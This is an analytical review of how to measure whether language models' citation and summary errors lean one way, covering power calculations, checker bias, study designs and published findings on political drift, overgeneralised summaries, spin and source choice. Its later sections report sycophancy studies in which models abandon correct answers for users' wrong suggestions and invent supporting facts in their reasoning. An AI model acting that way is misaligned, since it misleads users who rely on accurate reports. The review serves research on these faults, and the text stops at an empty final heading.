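A small sample can easily miss a real slant. Suppose the expected share is 50% and the true share is 60%. A researcher who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194 signed errors

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If 20% of citations are wrong, finding 194 errors means checking about 970 citations. Counting only major errors, at the 8% rate that Baethge and Jergas found among human authors, would take far more:

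| True share in one direction | Signed errors needed | Citations to check if 20% are wrong | Citations to check if 8% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 3,915 | about 9,790 |
| 60% | 194 | 970 | 2,425 |
| 70% | 47 | 235 | about 590 |

If 60% of a model's errors truly lean one way, a study with only 40 errors would detect that slant about one time in five. It would need at least 27 errors (67.5%) on one side to reach significance, so any slant it did detect would look bigger than it was.

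These figures are minimums because they assume that every error has a direction and that errors are independent. If a third of the errors have no direction, the number of citations needed rises from 970 to about 1,455. A model that misreads a trial once may also repeat the mistake throughout a report, and the repeats add little evidence about whether there is a slant.

### When the checker creates the slant

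Balanced errors can look slanted if the checker catches one kind more easily. Suppose a text contains 100 errors that favour melatonin and 100 that go against it. If the checker catches 60% of the first kind and 90% of the second, perhaps because it is biased towards melatonin, it will find 60 errors in favour and 90 against, so the text will look slanted against melatonin.

| | Favour melatonin | Against melatonin |
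|---|---|---|
| Errors in the text | 100 | 100 |
| Caught | 60 | 90 |
| Left | 40 | 10 |

After an editor corrects the caught errors, 80% of the errors left in the published text will favour melatonin. A researcher who counts the caught errors will report a lean against melatonin, because 60% of them go that way, with a p-value of about 0.02. Both leans come from which errors were caught, not from the author.

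Some evidence suggests that human reviewers check papers for errors unevenly. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent versions of an invented paper to reviewers for a behaviourist journal. The paper was about whether rewards undermine children's interest in a task. Its methods were the same in every version, but its results either supported or contradicted behaviourist views. By accident, the paper gave a number of children that did not fit the procedure it described. This mistake was pointed out by 25% of the reviewers who read results supporting behaviourist views and 71% of those who read results contradicting them.

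The percentages imply just 3 of 12 reviewers in one group and 10 of 14 in the other, and Mahoney had not planned to measure this. Among reviewers given mixed results, 54% noticed the slip if the discussion section favoured their view and 29% if it did not, which is the reverse of what bias would predict.

Science News' *Journal bias* describes a later experiment in which Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon, and his team deliberately put five errors into each of two versions of a manuscript. One version reported a positive finding and the other an equivocal one. The team sent them to more than 200 reviewers, who found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85, about twice as many, in the equivocal one. The reviewers may have favoured positive results in general, so this isn't direct evidence about their views on the treatment.

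Software can have a similar problem, even though it has no opinion on the subject. Statcheck treats a test as two-tailed (looking for an effect in either direction) unless the article mentions a one-tailed test. If an article reports a one-tailed test without saying so, a correct result can look like an error in favour of significance. This could account for some of the lean that Nuijten and colleagues found.

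The researcher can correct for this by estimating the catch rate separately for each direction. Dividing the 60 errors caught in one direction by 0.6 and the 90 caught in the other by 0.9 recovers the 100 errors on each side. Dividing both by the average catch rate of 75% gives 80 and 120, so the false slant remains. If the checker also flags accurate citations, the researcher has to estimate the false-flag rate for each direction as well.

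*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one correction between two models can produce a confident estimate that points the wrong way. Fiedler had judge models mark exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured each judge with Youden's *J*. For an error checker, *J* is the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by *J*, so a low *J* magnifies the effect of any such mismatch. In one set of simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

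Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to directions of error, so anyone using a judge to measure slant should report its *J* separately for favourable and unfavourable errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's accuracy on cases that people have also labelled, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from those cases. For measuring slant, planted mistakes would be safer than human labels, because the labellers may miss the same kind of error as the judge. The researcher could alter equal numbers of accurate sentences in each direction and count how many of each the judge catches.

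### Choosing papers and describing them

Slant in the errors is also distinct from selective citation. Suppose ten studies support melatonin and ten oppose it. A model that cites nine opposing studies and three supporting ones has cited selectively, even if it describes all twelve correctly. If it instead cites all twenty but softens five of the opposing findings, its citation is not selective, but its errors favor melatonin.

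Selective citation should be measured as a share of the available papers, and misdescription as a share of the cited papers. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, a study of research on the plastics chemical bisphenol A, found that papers concluding the chemical was harmful were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than negative ones.

Reviews that cite selectively may also reach different conclusions. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* looked at how reviews cited four trials of fat-controlled diets for people with heart disease. Reviews that cited more of the trials were more likely to reach no clear conclusion. The 17 neutral reviews made 46 of their 68 possible citations, a higher proportion than across all the reviews. It is unclear which causes which, since an author who has already taken a side may feel less need to cite everything.

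A model asked to attack a conclusion should choose opposing papers, but it should still describe them accurately. Its choice of papers makes slant harder to measure because it changes *o* in the formula above. For example, a model told to attack melatonin may cite mostly opposing papers, and one told to defend it may cite mostly supporting ones. Their errors could then lean in different directions even if both models were equally careless with every paper.

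Some cases could be classed as either biased citation or misdescription. For example, a sentence may accurately report one result from a trial but leave out the main result, which was negative. Brewin counts this kind of selective reporting as a form of biased citation. A coder could also call it a misdescription if the sentence implies that the reported result was the trial's overall finding. Either rule works if the researcher chooses it before seeing which side it helps.

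### Crossing the prior view with the assignment

The original melatonin example has only one combination of prior view and assignment. A better experiment uses all four, with these predictions for the share of errors that favour the conclusion, relative to undirected error:

| Model's prior view | Assignment | If the prior view governs | If the assignment governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the conclusion | Challenge it | Higher | Lower |
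| Accepts the conclusion | Defend it | Higher | Higher |
| Rejects the conclusion | Challenge it | Lower | Lower |
| Rejects the conclusion | Defend it | Lower | Higher |

If neither the model's prior view nor its assignment matters, all four shares should be about the same, so the experiment doesn't depend on a 50% baseline. If both matter, comparing models that accept the conclusion with models that reject it shows the effect of the prior view, and comparing challenging with defending shows the effect of the assignment. If the two effects cancel out in the first row, they will reinforce each other in the second.

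Every model should have to describe the same papers, so that the choice of papers doesn't affect the result. The study also needs models with different prior views on the same question, since a single model normally has only one. Two models will also differ in other ways that could be mistaken for an effect of their views, so the study should use several questions on which they disagree, and which model takes which side should vary between questions.

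The extra certainty requires a large sample. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% across two conditions takes about 388 errors in each condition, because the researcher has to estimate both shares. If the four combinations are the same size, each needs 194 errors, for a total of 776. At a 20% error rate, the researcher would have to check about 3,880 citations to find that many.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used much of this design to study persuasion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They tested o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. To measure the models' prior views, they asked each question five times, took the most common answer, and then asked a reworded version. They discarded any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. In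 debates where both models presented their arguments at the same time, each model argued both sides.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their prior view. However, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to choose the same side of a question no matter which model defended it, with average agreement of about 78% to 86% depending on the format. If the judge usually shared the debaters' views, the models could have won more often on their own side without arguing any better. Another judge, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments without being told the models' views and rated arguments against a model's prior view as clearer and more relevant than arguments for it. The study did not measure how accurately the models described sources, so its design could be adapted to test for a slant in citations, but its results don't show whether there is one.

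The instructions also must not hint at what the user believes. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's prior view, the models often chose to defend the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their prior view without such a description. A request to "challenge this conclusion" could have a similar effect if the model infers that the user doubts the conclusion.

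### Coding the errors blind

The people who code the errors should know neither the model's prior view nor its assigned side. One way to ensure this is to split the work between two coders. The first sees a citing sentence beside the source, without the rest of the report, and decides whether the sentence understates the finding, exaggerates it or reports it correctly. The second sees only the source and decides whether it supports or opposes the target conclusion. An error favours the conclusion if it understates an opposing finding or exaggerates a supporting one, and counts against the conclusion if it understates a supporting finding or exaggerates an opposing one. If an error reverses a finding, the first coder can treat it as an extreme understatement.

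Wording such as "even the best trials failed to show" can still reveal the assigned side, so someone may first need to rewrite the sentences neutrally while keeping any exaggeration.

The second coder also needs a rule for papers whose conclusions do not match their data. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a study of research on swimming and childhood asthma, recorded both the conclusion each paper stated and the one its data supported, and found that they sometimes differed. If a paper claims a benefit that its data do not show, a citing sentence that says "no benefit" misstates the paper's conclusion but matches its data.

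Published citation studies have used parts of this method, but apparently none has used all of it. Baethge and Jergas report that most studies of quotation errors used two independent raters, but these studies generally graded errors by severity rather than by direction. Greenberg coded the stance of each citation but did not record which way every misdescription leaned.

Letrud and Hernes report no blinding, and one of their rules favoured their hypothesis. When an article correctly described a critique of the Hawthorne effect but then treated the effect as real in its own methods or results, they counted the article as affirming the effect. This rule is a defensible way to code an article's stance, but it would be wrong as a measure of misdescription, because the article described the critique accurately.

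## Which way do the errors lean when nobody asks for a side?

Most people who ask a model to summarise a paper or answer a question from an article do not tell it which side to take. If the errors still lean one way, the cause must be the model, its sources or the way researchers measured the lean. The largest study of this question used political news, not research papers.

### Unsupported sentences about political news

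In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used 21,727 American news articles from 2012 to 2022 that experts had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about each article. Llama and three other small or older models then answered the question using only the article. A detector program flagged each sentence in the answers that the article contradicted or did not support. A classifier then labelled the flagged sentences as left-leaning or right-leaning, leaving out those from answers about centre articles.

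| Model | Sentences flagged | Left-leaning share of flagged sentences | Left-leaning share, right-leaning articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| All four | – | 67.5% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models drift left when they depart from their source, even if the source leans right. Across thousands of flagged sentences, the shares that drifted left differ from 50% by more than chance can explain. But 50% may not be what a model with no lean would have scored.

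That depends on the classifier, which was trained on whole articles and scored an F1 of 0.74 on articles it had not seen. It labelled 77% of the left-leaning articles and 30% of the right-leaning ones as left, so it would label about 53% of a balanced set as left. Wang and colleagues argue that an asymmetry this small cannot account for 67.5%. If the classifier labelled sentences as accurately as articles, they would be right, and the true lean would be larger than they report. The usual correction would give (67.5 − 30) ÷ (77 − 30), or 80%, for all articles and 71% for right-leaning ones.

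But single sentences are much harder to classify. "The Senate passed the bill in March" has no political leaning, yet the classifier must label it left or right. Suppose 80% of the flagged sentences are neutral like this, and the classifier labels 65% of those left. If the other 20% split evenly between left and right, it would label 62% of the total left, which is close to the 63% for right-leaning articles, even though the errors had no lean.

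The published figures imply that the classifier classified about 70% of the sentences flagged as unsupported in left-leaning articles as left-leaning, compared with 63% of those in right-leaning articles. That gap is 7 points, while the gap for whole articles was 47. Either the unsupported sentences reflect little of the article's politics, or the classifier can barely detect politics in a single sentence.

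The obvious check is to run the classifier on the supported sentences from the same answers. If it also labelled about two thirds of those as left-leaning, the lean would not be specific to hallucinations. Wang and colleagues do not report this figure, although most sentences in their answers were supported.

The detector is about 90% accurate, so it must sometimes flag sentences that the article does support. If it flagged just 4% of supported sentences, about half of GPT-4o-Mini's flagged sentences would be false alarms. The left-leaning share of GPT-4o-Mini's flagged sentences was about the same as Mistral's, which weakly hints that the classifier also calls most supported sentences left. But we would equally expect similar shares if the detector rarely raised false alarms.

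One analysis in the paper avoids the 50% baseline by comparing flagged sentences with each other. Wang and colleagues measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when one word is clearly the most likely. Entropy averaged 0.64 in flagged sentences and 0.32 in supported ones, which suggests that the models were often guessing. Among flagged sentences, each extra unit of entropy multiplied the odds of a left label by 2.32 for DeepSeek and 1.47 for Llama, with no clear relationship for Mistral. But a whole unit is a large increase. An increase of 0.32, the gap between the two averages, would raise a left-leaning share from 67% to about 73% for DeepSeek and from 64% to about 67% for Llama.

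The study therefore shows only that a classifier labeled most unsupported sentences left-leaning, not that the models' errors lean left. It also did not code errors by direction.

### When a source contradicts what the model learned

Wang and colleagues think unsupported sentences show what a model relies on when it stops following the source. A *knowledge conflict*, in which the source contradicts what the model learned in training, is a more direct test of the model's prior view. Suppose most of the training text says that melatonin works, and a user gives the model a new trial that found no effect. If the model reports "a modest benefit", its prior view may have overridden the trial's result.

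An experimenter could test this by giving the model two versions of the same trial, one that found a benefit and one that found none, and asking for a summary of each. Random errors would distort both versions about equally, but errors that came from a prior view would mainly distort the version that contradicted it. The news study could not make this comparison because it had only one version of each article. It also combined sentences that contradicted the article with sentences that only added to it.

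Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, asked small models whether news items were true, including items about events after the models' training data ended. Each item had a true version and a negated one, and a model scored only if it judged both correctly. Llama 3 8B scored 26% on older news and 21% on newer news. Random guessing would score 25%, so even the result for older news is no evidence that the model knew the answers. The models had no article to consult, so the test shows that they are unreliable about recent events, but not whether they would misreport a source that described those events.

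### Summaries that claim more than the paper

The evidence of a lean is better for summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

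They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop a number or a restriction, so that a finding about the patients in a trial becomes a finding about patients in general. It can also move a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the dose, the placebo or the 26 weeks.

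Peters and Chin-Yee also counted summaries that narrowed a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, so the models had four times as many chances to broaden a conclusion as to narrow one. The table therefore divides each count by the number of abstracts that could have changed in that direction. All the figures come from prompts that simply asked for a summary.

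| Model | Abstracts | Narrow conclusions broadened | Broad conclusions narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 200 | 10 of 92 (11%) | 13 of 108 (12%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 23 of 92 (25%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 200 | 41 of 92 (45%) | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 200 | 43 of 92 (47%) | 17 of 108 (16%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
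| ChatGPT-4.5 | 100 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| DeepSeek | 100 | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 100 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100 | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

If the changes leaned neither way, the two percentages in each row would be about equal. The percentages are about equal for Claude 2 and nearly so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and both LLaMA models, the lean towards broader claims is far too large to be due to chance. The newer models' narrowing rates are rough estimates because each is based on only 20 abstracts.

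Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, and they suggest using Claude for scientific summaries. That advice is less well supported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose result was practically the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise. Compared with the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 2.3 times as high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064) and about 2.4 times as high for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047).

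Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles, taken from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Because this is a ratio of odds, broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common in the models' summaries. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had one, about 68% of the models' would, a little over twice as many.

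Style may also explain part of that gap. In every published result for the older models, the number of summaries counted as broader equals the number that changed from past to present tense. Some of these changes are trivial, such as saying that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated". Leading medical journals often prefer the past tense, and experts who write for doctors may follow that convention, but nobody had told the models to. Tense doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since GPT-4 Turbo replaced specific claims with unqualified ones in 51 of 200 summaries and did the reverse in 17.

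When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion rose by 90%. ChatGPT-4o broadened 61 abstracts, up from 48, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 14 to 8. Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds by 76%.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the original result. Models rated scientific conclusions and *generics* (unqualified statements such as "parental warmth is protective") more highly than lay people and experts did. ChatGPT-5's written comments favored generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. Models that favor generics might also write more of them, but the study did not measure summaries to test this.

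The lean towards broader claims also applies to negative findings, so it is different from a lean towards one side of a dispute. One trial found that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and GPT-3.5 turned this into the general claim that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. If a model broadens findings on both sides, the side with more papers in the review benefits more.

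When a user asks a model to attack a conclusion, its general tendency to overstate findings could be mistaken for an effect of the assignment. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed 3, so only 6% of its changes weakened the finding. If its other errors followed the same pattern, and 70% of the papers it misdescribed opposed melatonin, only about 32% of the errors would favour melatonin, because most would overstate papers that oppose it.

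Summaries of other kinds of text can have the opposite fault and flatten the tone of the original. Alessa and colleagues had four older models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify the tone of each original and summary. GPT-3.5 made 7.9% of the reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative, so its errors did not lean either way. It did flatten the reviews, moving 11.3% towards neutral and only 3.1% away from it.

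Another model in that test, Phi-3-mini, made 23.8% of the reviews more negative and 10.7% of them more positive. Most of the negative shifts were positive reviews that became neutral. A model that toned down praise and criticism equally would produce the same pattern if the sample contained many more positive reviews than negative ones, so the difference may not reflect a bias against the products.

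### Spin and null results

Sometimes the exaggeration is already in the source. Medical researchers call reporting *spin* when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for instance by drawing attention away from a main outcome that was not statistically significant. In one sample of trials with a nonsignificant main outcome, about 60% of the abstracts contained spin.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin affects how models read a trial. They used 30 cancer-trial abstracts that overstated the treatment's benefit even though every main outcome was non-significant. Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten each abstract without spin and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A", so readers could not rely on what they already knew about a drug.

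Twenty-two models, all from 2024 or earlier, rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, they rated it 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for the cancer researchers and clinicians in the earlier study. For example, GPT-4o Mini gave one screening method a 7 in the version with spin, which stressed a favourable result for women with mildly abnormal tests, and a 3 in the rewritten version, which reported no significant difference overall.

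The models probably followed each abstract's own conclusion more closely than the experts did, so the gap of 3.38 points doesn't mean they were simply more gullible. A gap can be large because the spun version is rated too high or because the plain version is rated appropriately low. The rewritten abstracts state that the treatment "was not more effective", and a reader who follows that conclusion will rate the treatment much lower.

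In a narrow sense, that makes the models faithful. If an abstract calls a treatment "at least as effective" as its rival and a review repeats this, a checker that compares the two will find no misdescription. The usual error rates may therefore miss errors of this kind. Unlike overgeneralisation, these errors always lean towards the treatment, because spin by definition favours it. Trials that found no benefit are the best evidence against a treatment, so a critic who relies on a model's reading of their abstracts could miss some of that evidence.

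The effect carried over into other tasks. All 22 models wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts, and three of them then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Treatments scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the rating model, when the original abstract had spin. Yun and colleagues did not test human readers, and they say it is unclear whether the summaries amplified the spin or passed it on.

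When asked about spin, the models identified it correctly in 67% of cases on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 97%. Telling the models which abstracts contained spin cut the gap in ratings from 3.38 to 1.94. Having each model look for spin before rating the treatment cut it to 1.14, still above the experts' 0.71.

Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. The gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, and the instruction to first look for spin helped less. They suspect GPT-4o's rewriting partly caused the smaller gap.

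None of this evidence measures how often models turn a null result into a positive one when they cite a paper. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), an early study of models as paper reviewers, has two relevant test cases. In one, two abstracts described the same experiment on coffee and walking speed, which found no significant difference (p = 0.35). One abstract correctly said that the statistical test had failed to reject the null hypothesis, and the other wrongly said that the test had accepted it. The model passed this case but failed the other, which tested for a bias towards positive results. One pair of abstracts per question is too little to generalise from, especially with a model from 2023.

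Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, so a model trained on the literature may predict too often that treatments work. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing this on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Models would estimate each trial's chance of success using only what researchers knew when it began. The hypothesis is that they would overestimate the chances of trials that failed, but the paper reports no results.

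### Which sources a model chooses

A model can also tilt a review through the sources it selects. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements from memory. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The preference for highly cited papers remained after the researchers controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors, and they found similar results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

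A preference for famous papers would favour whichever side of a dispute already has more of them, whatever that side's political or scientific position. In the muscle disease literature that Greenberg studied, a model that chose by fame would have repeated the existing imbalance in citations. Algaba and colleagues did not test models with retrieval, which may choose differently.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, found a political lean in the choice of news outlets. They gave three small commercial models a list of four left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning outlets, and asked them to prove or disprove 12 political statements. ChatGPT and Claude mostly named left-leaning outlets, while Gemini rarely named any outlet on the list. The researchers could find nothing resembling 3,990 of the 4,096 headlines that ChatGPT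 cited, so it was mostly not choosing between real articles. With only 12 statements, the topics may also have affected which outlets seemed relevant.

In one case, the selection of papers changed the orientation of a review. For *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) assembled 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Claude picked the 31 it rated most relevant, two of the researchers agreed on their own 31, and Claude wrote a review from each set with the same prompt. Nobody had asked for a particular orientation, but the review based on Claude's selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' selection was critical of the field's dominant theory and emphasised power and the legacy of colonialism.

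The two selections shared only six papers, which Lahlou and colleagues take as an indirect sign that models favour the mainstream. Two random selections of 31 from 280 would share three or four, so Claude and the researchers barely agreed on what was relevant. But the two researchers did not agree very well with each other either (kappa of 0.31), so the small overlap is weak evidence of a bias specific to the model. The comparison also involved one topic and one review from each selection, and a model can write different reviews from the same papers.

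The review based on the researchers' selection left out 11 of the 31 papers and described the dominant theory only through its critics. It also cited an accurate figure in a misleading way. In one study of Dutch farms, nature conservation provided less than 10% of income for 81% of the farms. The review used this figure to question whether market-based approaches to sustainability are viable, but the study had used it in a discussion of how subsidies had been essential to keep farmers doing conservation work.

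## Which way do the errors lean when the user or the task takes a side?

A user can push a model towards one side of a dispute by revealing an opinion ("I've never believed melatonin does anything. What did this trial find?") or by assigning a side ("Write the strongest case against melatonin from these trials"). A user who reveals an opinion but asks what a trial found still needs a neutral description, so any drift towards the user's view is a fault. When the user assigns a side, the model should argue for it but still describe the trials accurately. The two pressures often occur together, because people who ask for the case against a conclusion tend to doubt it.

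*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with views its user expresses or implies. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that researchers also use the word for excessive praise and for withholding criticism, which makes results hard to compare. Agreement with a false claim matters most for citation, because a model that accepts a user's false account of a trial may repeat it as the trial's finding.

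### Why training can reward agreement

After a model has learned from text, developers usually tune it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that say they are right, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, even though nobody intended to reward it.

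A mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. A standard reward model would score that answer higher by ln(60 ÷ 40), or 0.405. At the optimum of the usual training objective, the odds of an answer are multiplied by

e^(score difference ÷ β)

where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With a β of 0.1, the factor is about 58, so a model that used to agree half the time would now agree 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and raters reward accuracy too, so the sum shows only how a slight taste can become a habit.

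Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) note in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* that earlier researchers mostly blame this process. Users' reactions may add to the pressure. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people discussed real personal conflicts with a model. Those given a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using it.

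### When the user suggests an answer

Seo and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) roughly 42,600 factual questions with short, checkable answers. Each model answered every question without a suggestion from the user, with a correct suggestion, and with a wrong one. The suggestions came in 21 wordings, such as "I am very sure that the answer is X".

Averaged across topics, wrong suggestions led the models to change 19.5% of the answers they had got right on their own to wrong ones. For science and technology the figure was 15.5%. Correct suggestions fixed 52.8% of the wrong answers. The wrong answers came mostly from questions the models had learned little about, where any suggestion would have more influence, so the difference doesn't mean the models could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

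The effect of a wrong suggestion depended heavily on how the user worded it. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Crediting the suggestion to an expert in the area had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points. Users' claims that they were experts themselves, or that the answer was for an important project, made little difference. The "we" result is hard to interpret because a model asked what "we" think could reasonably repeat the suggestion, and Seo and colleagues concede that this wording may change the task. The expert result is more relevant to research, where people often tell a model what a leading figure in the field believes.

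Asking a model to reason before it answers usually makes it less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six models from early 2025 or before. Without reasoning, Qwen 2.5 7B switched to the user's wrong suggestion on 38% of the questions it had first answered correctly. With reasoning, it switched on 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often with reasoning, at 17% compared with 8% without it.

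Feng and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. When a model moved towards the user's wrong answer, its reasoning often contained faulty logic, miscalculations or invented facts that supported that answer. On questions of opinion, it left out the arguments against the user's view. These look like errors that lean towards the user, but their direction is partly a result of how the cases were selected. Sound reasoning rarely leads to a wrong answer, so the reasoning given for a wrong answer will usually contain a mistake that supports it, whatever made the model choose that answer.

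### Telling the model's own view from an echo

If a model tells a doubter that melatonin doesn't work, it may be echoing the doubter or giving its prior view. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by having Claude Opus 4.6 play an undecided user, one who accepts a claim and one who rejects it. A model has its own position if it gives all three the same verdict, and is sycophantic if it agrees with both the believer and the doubter.

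One study tested 13 models on 38 topics, from vaccine safety to Brazilian pension reform, in five-turn conversations in Portuguese. In the direct version, the user asked for the model's opinion and kept pressing. In the debate version, the user never asked for an opinion, but either argued one side with growing force or, if undecided, explored both sides. A judge model then classified the model's last reply.

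| Model | Sycophantic, direct questions | Sycophantic, debate | Same position with every user, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 3% |
| Median of all 13 | 50% | 79% | – |

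According to the abstract, debate triggers sycophancy at two to three times the rate of direct questions, but the median rate was only 1.6 times as high. The rate rose for every model except Kimi K2, but it at least doubled only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Some models yielded to the user in debates on vaccines, climate change and evolution, though they had not done so when asked directly.

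A concession isn't necessarily a fault, because the debating user brought facts and examples for one side only, and the model may have been responding to a good argument rather than to the person. The judge looked for concessions, not false statements. Nogueira and colleagues therefore show that most models will take up either side of a dispute when a user argues it, but they don't show that the models misreport evidence while doing so.

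The study also suggests that a model's prior view is hard to measure. On 28 of the 38 topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell into a different category in debate than under direct questions. A researcher running the crossed design, in which models with opposing prior views both attack and defend a conclusion, could therefore rely on a stated view that the model drops as soon as someone argues with it.

Models' resistance also depends on what the user says. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 models, including several of the newest, on 240 short moral stories. After a model gave its verdict, the user either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the verdict without offering another. The table shows how much more often each model changed its verdict after the user's remark than in a control conversation without it.

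| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38 points | +5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +26 points | +4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13 points | +22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3 points | +15 points |

The models ranked almost unrelatedly under the two kinds of pressure. Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model in the debates, was the most easily swayed by a mild challenge. Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift in response to an opposing opinion, even on stories where they varied from one attempt to the next, so training on preferences doesn't inevitably produce a strong pull towards the user.

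For most of the other models, an opposing opinion from the user shifted verdicts by about 40 points more on those uncertain stories than on stories where the model always gave the same answer. This matters for disputed science, where mixed evidence may leave a model with no firm view. But a moral verdict has no source to check it against, and a model could change its verdict on melatonin while still reporting each trial correctly.

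### When the user wants a particular result

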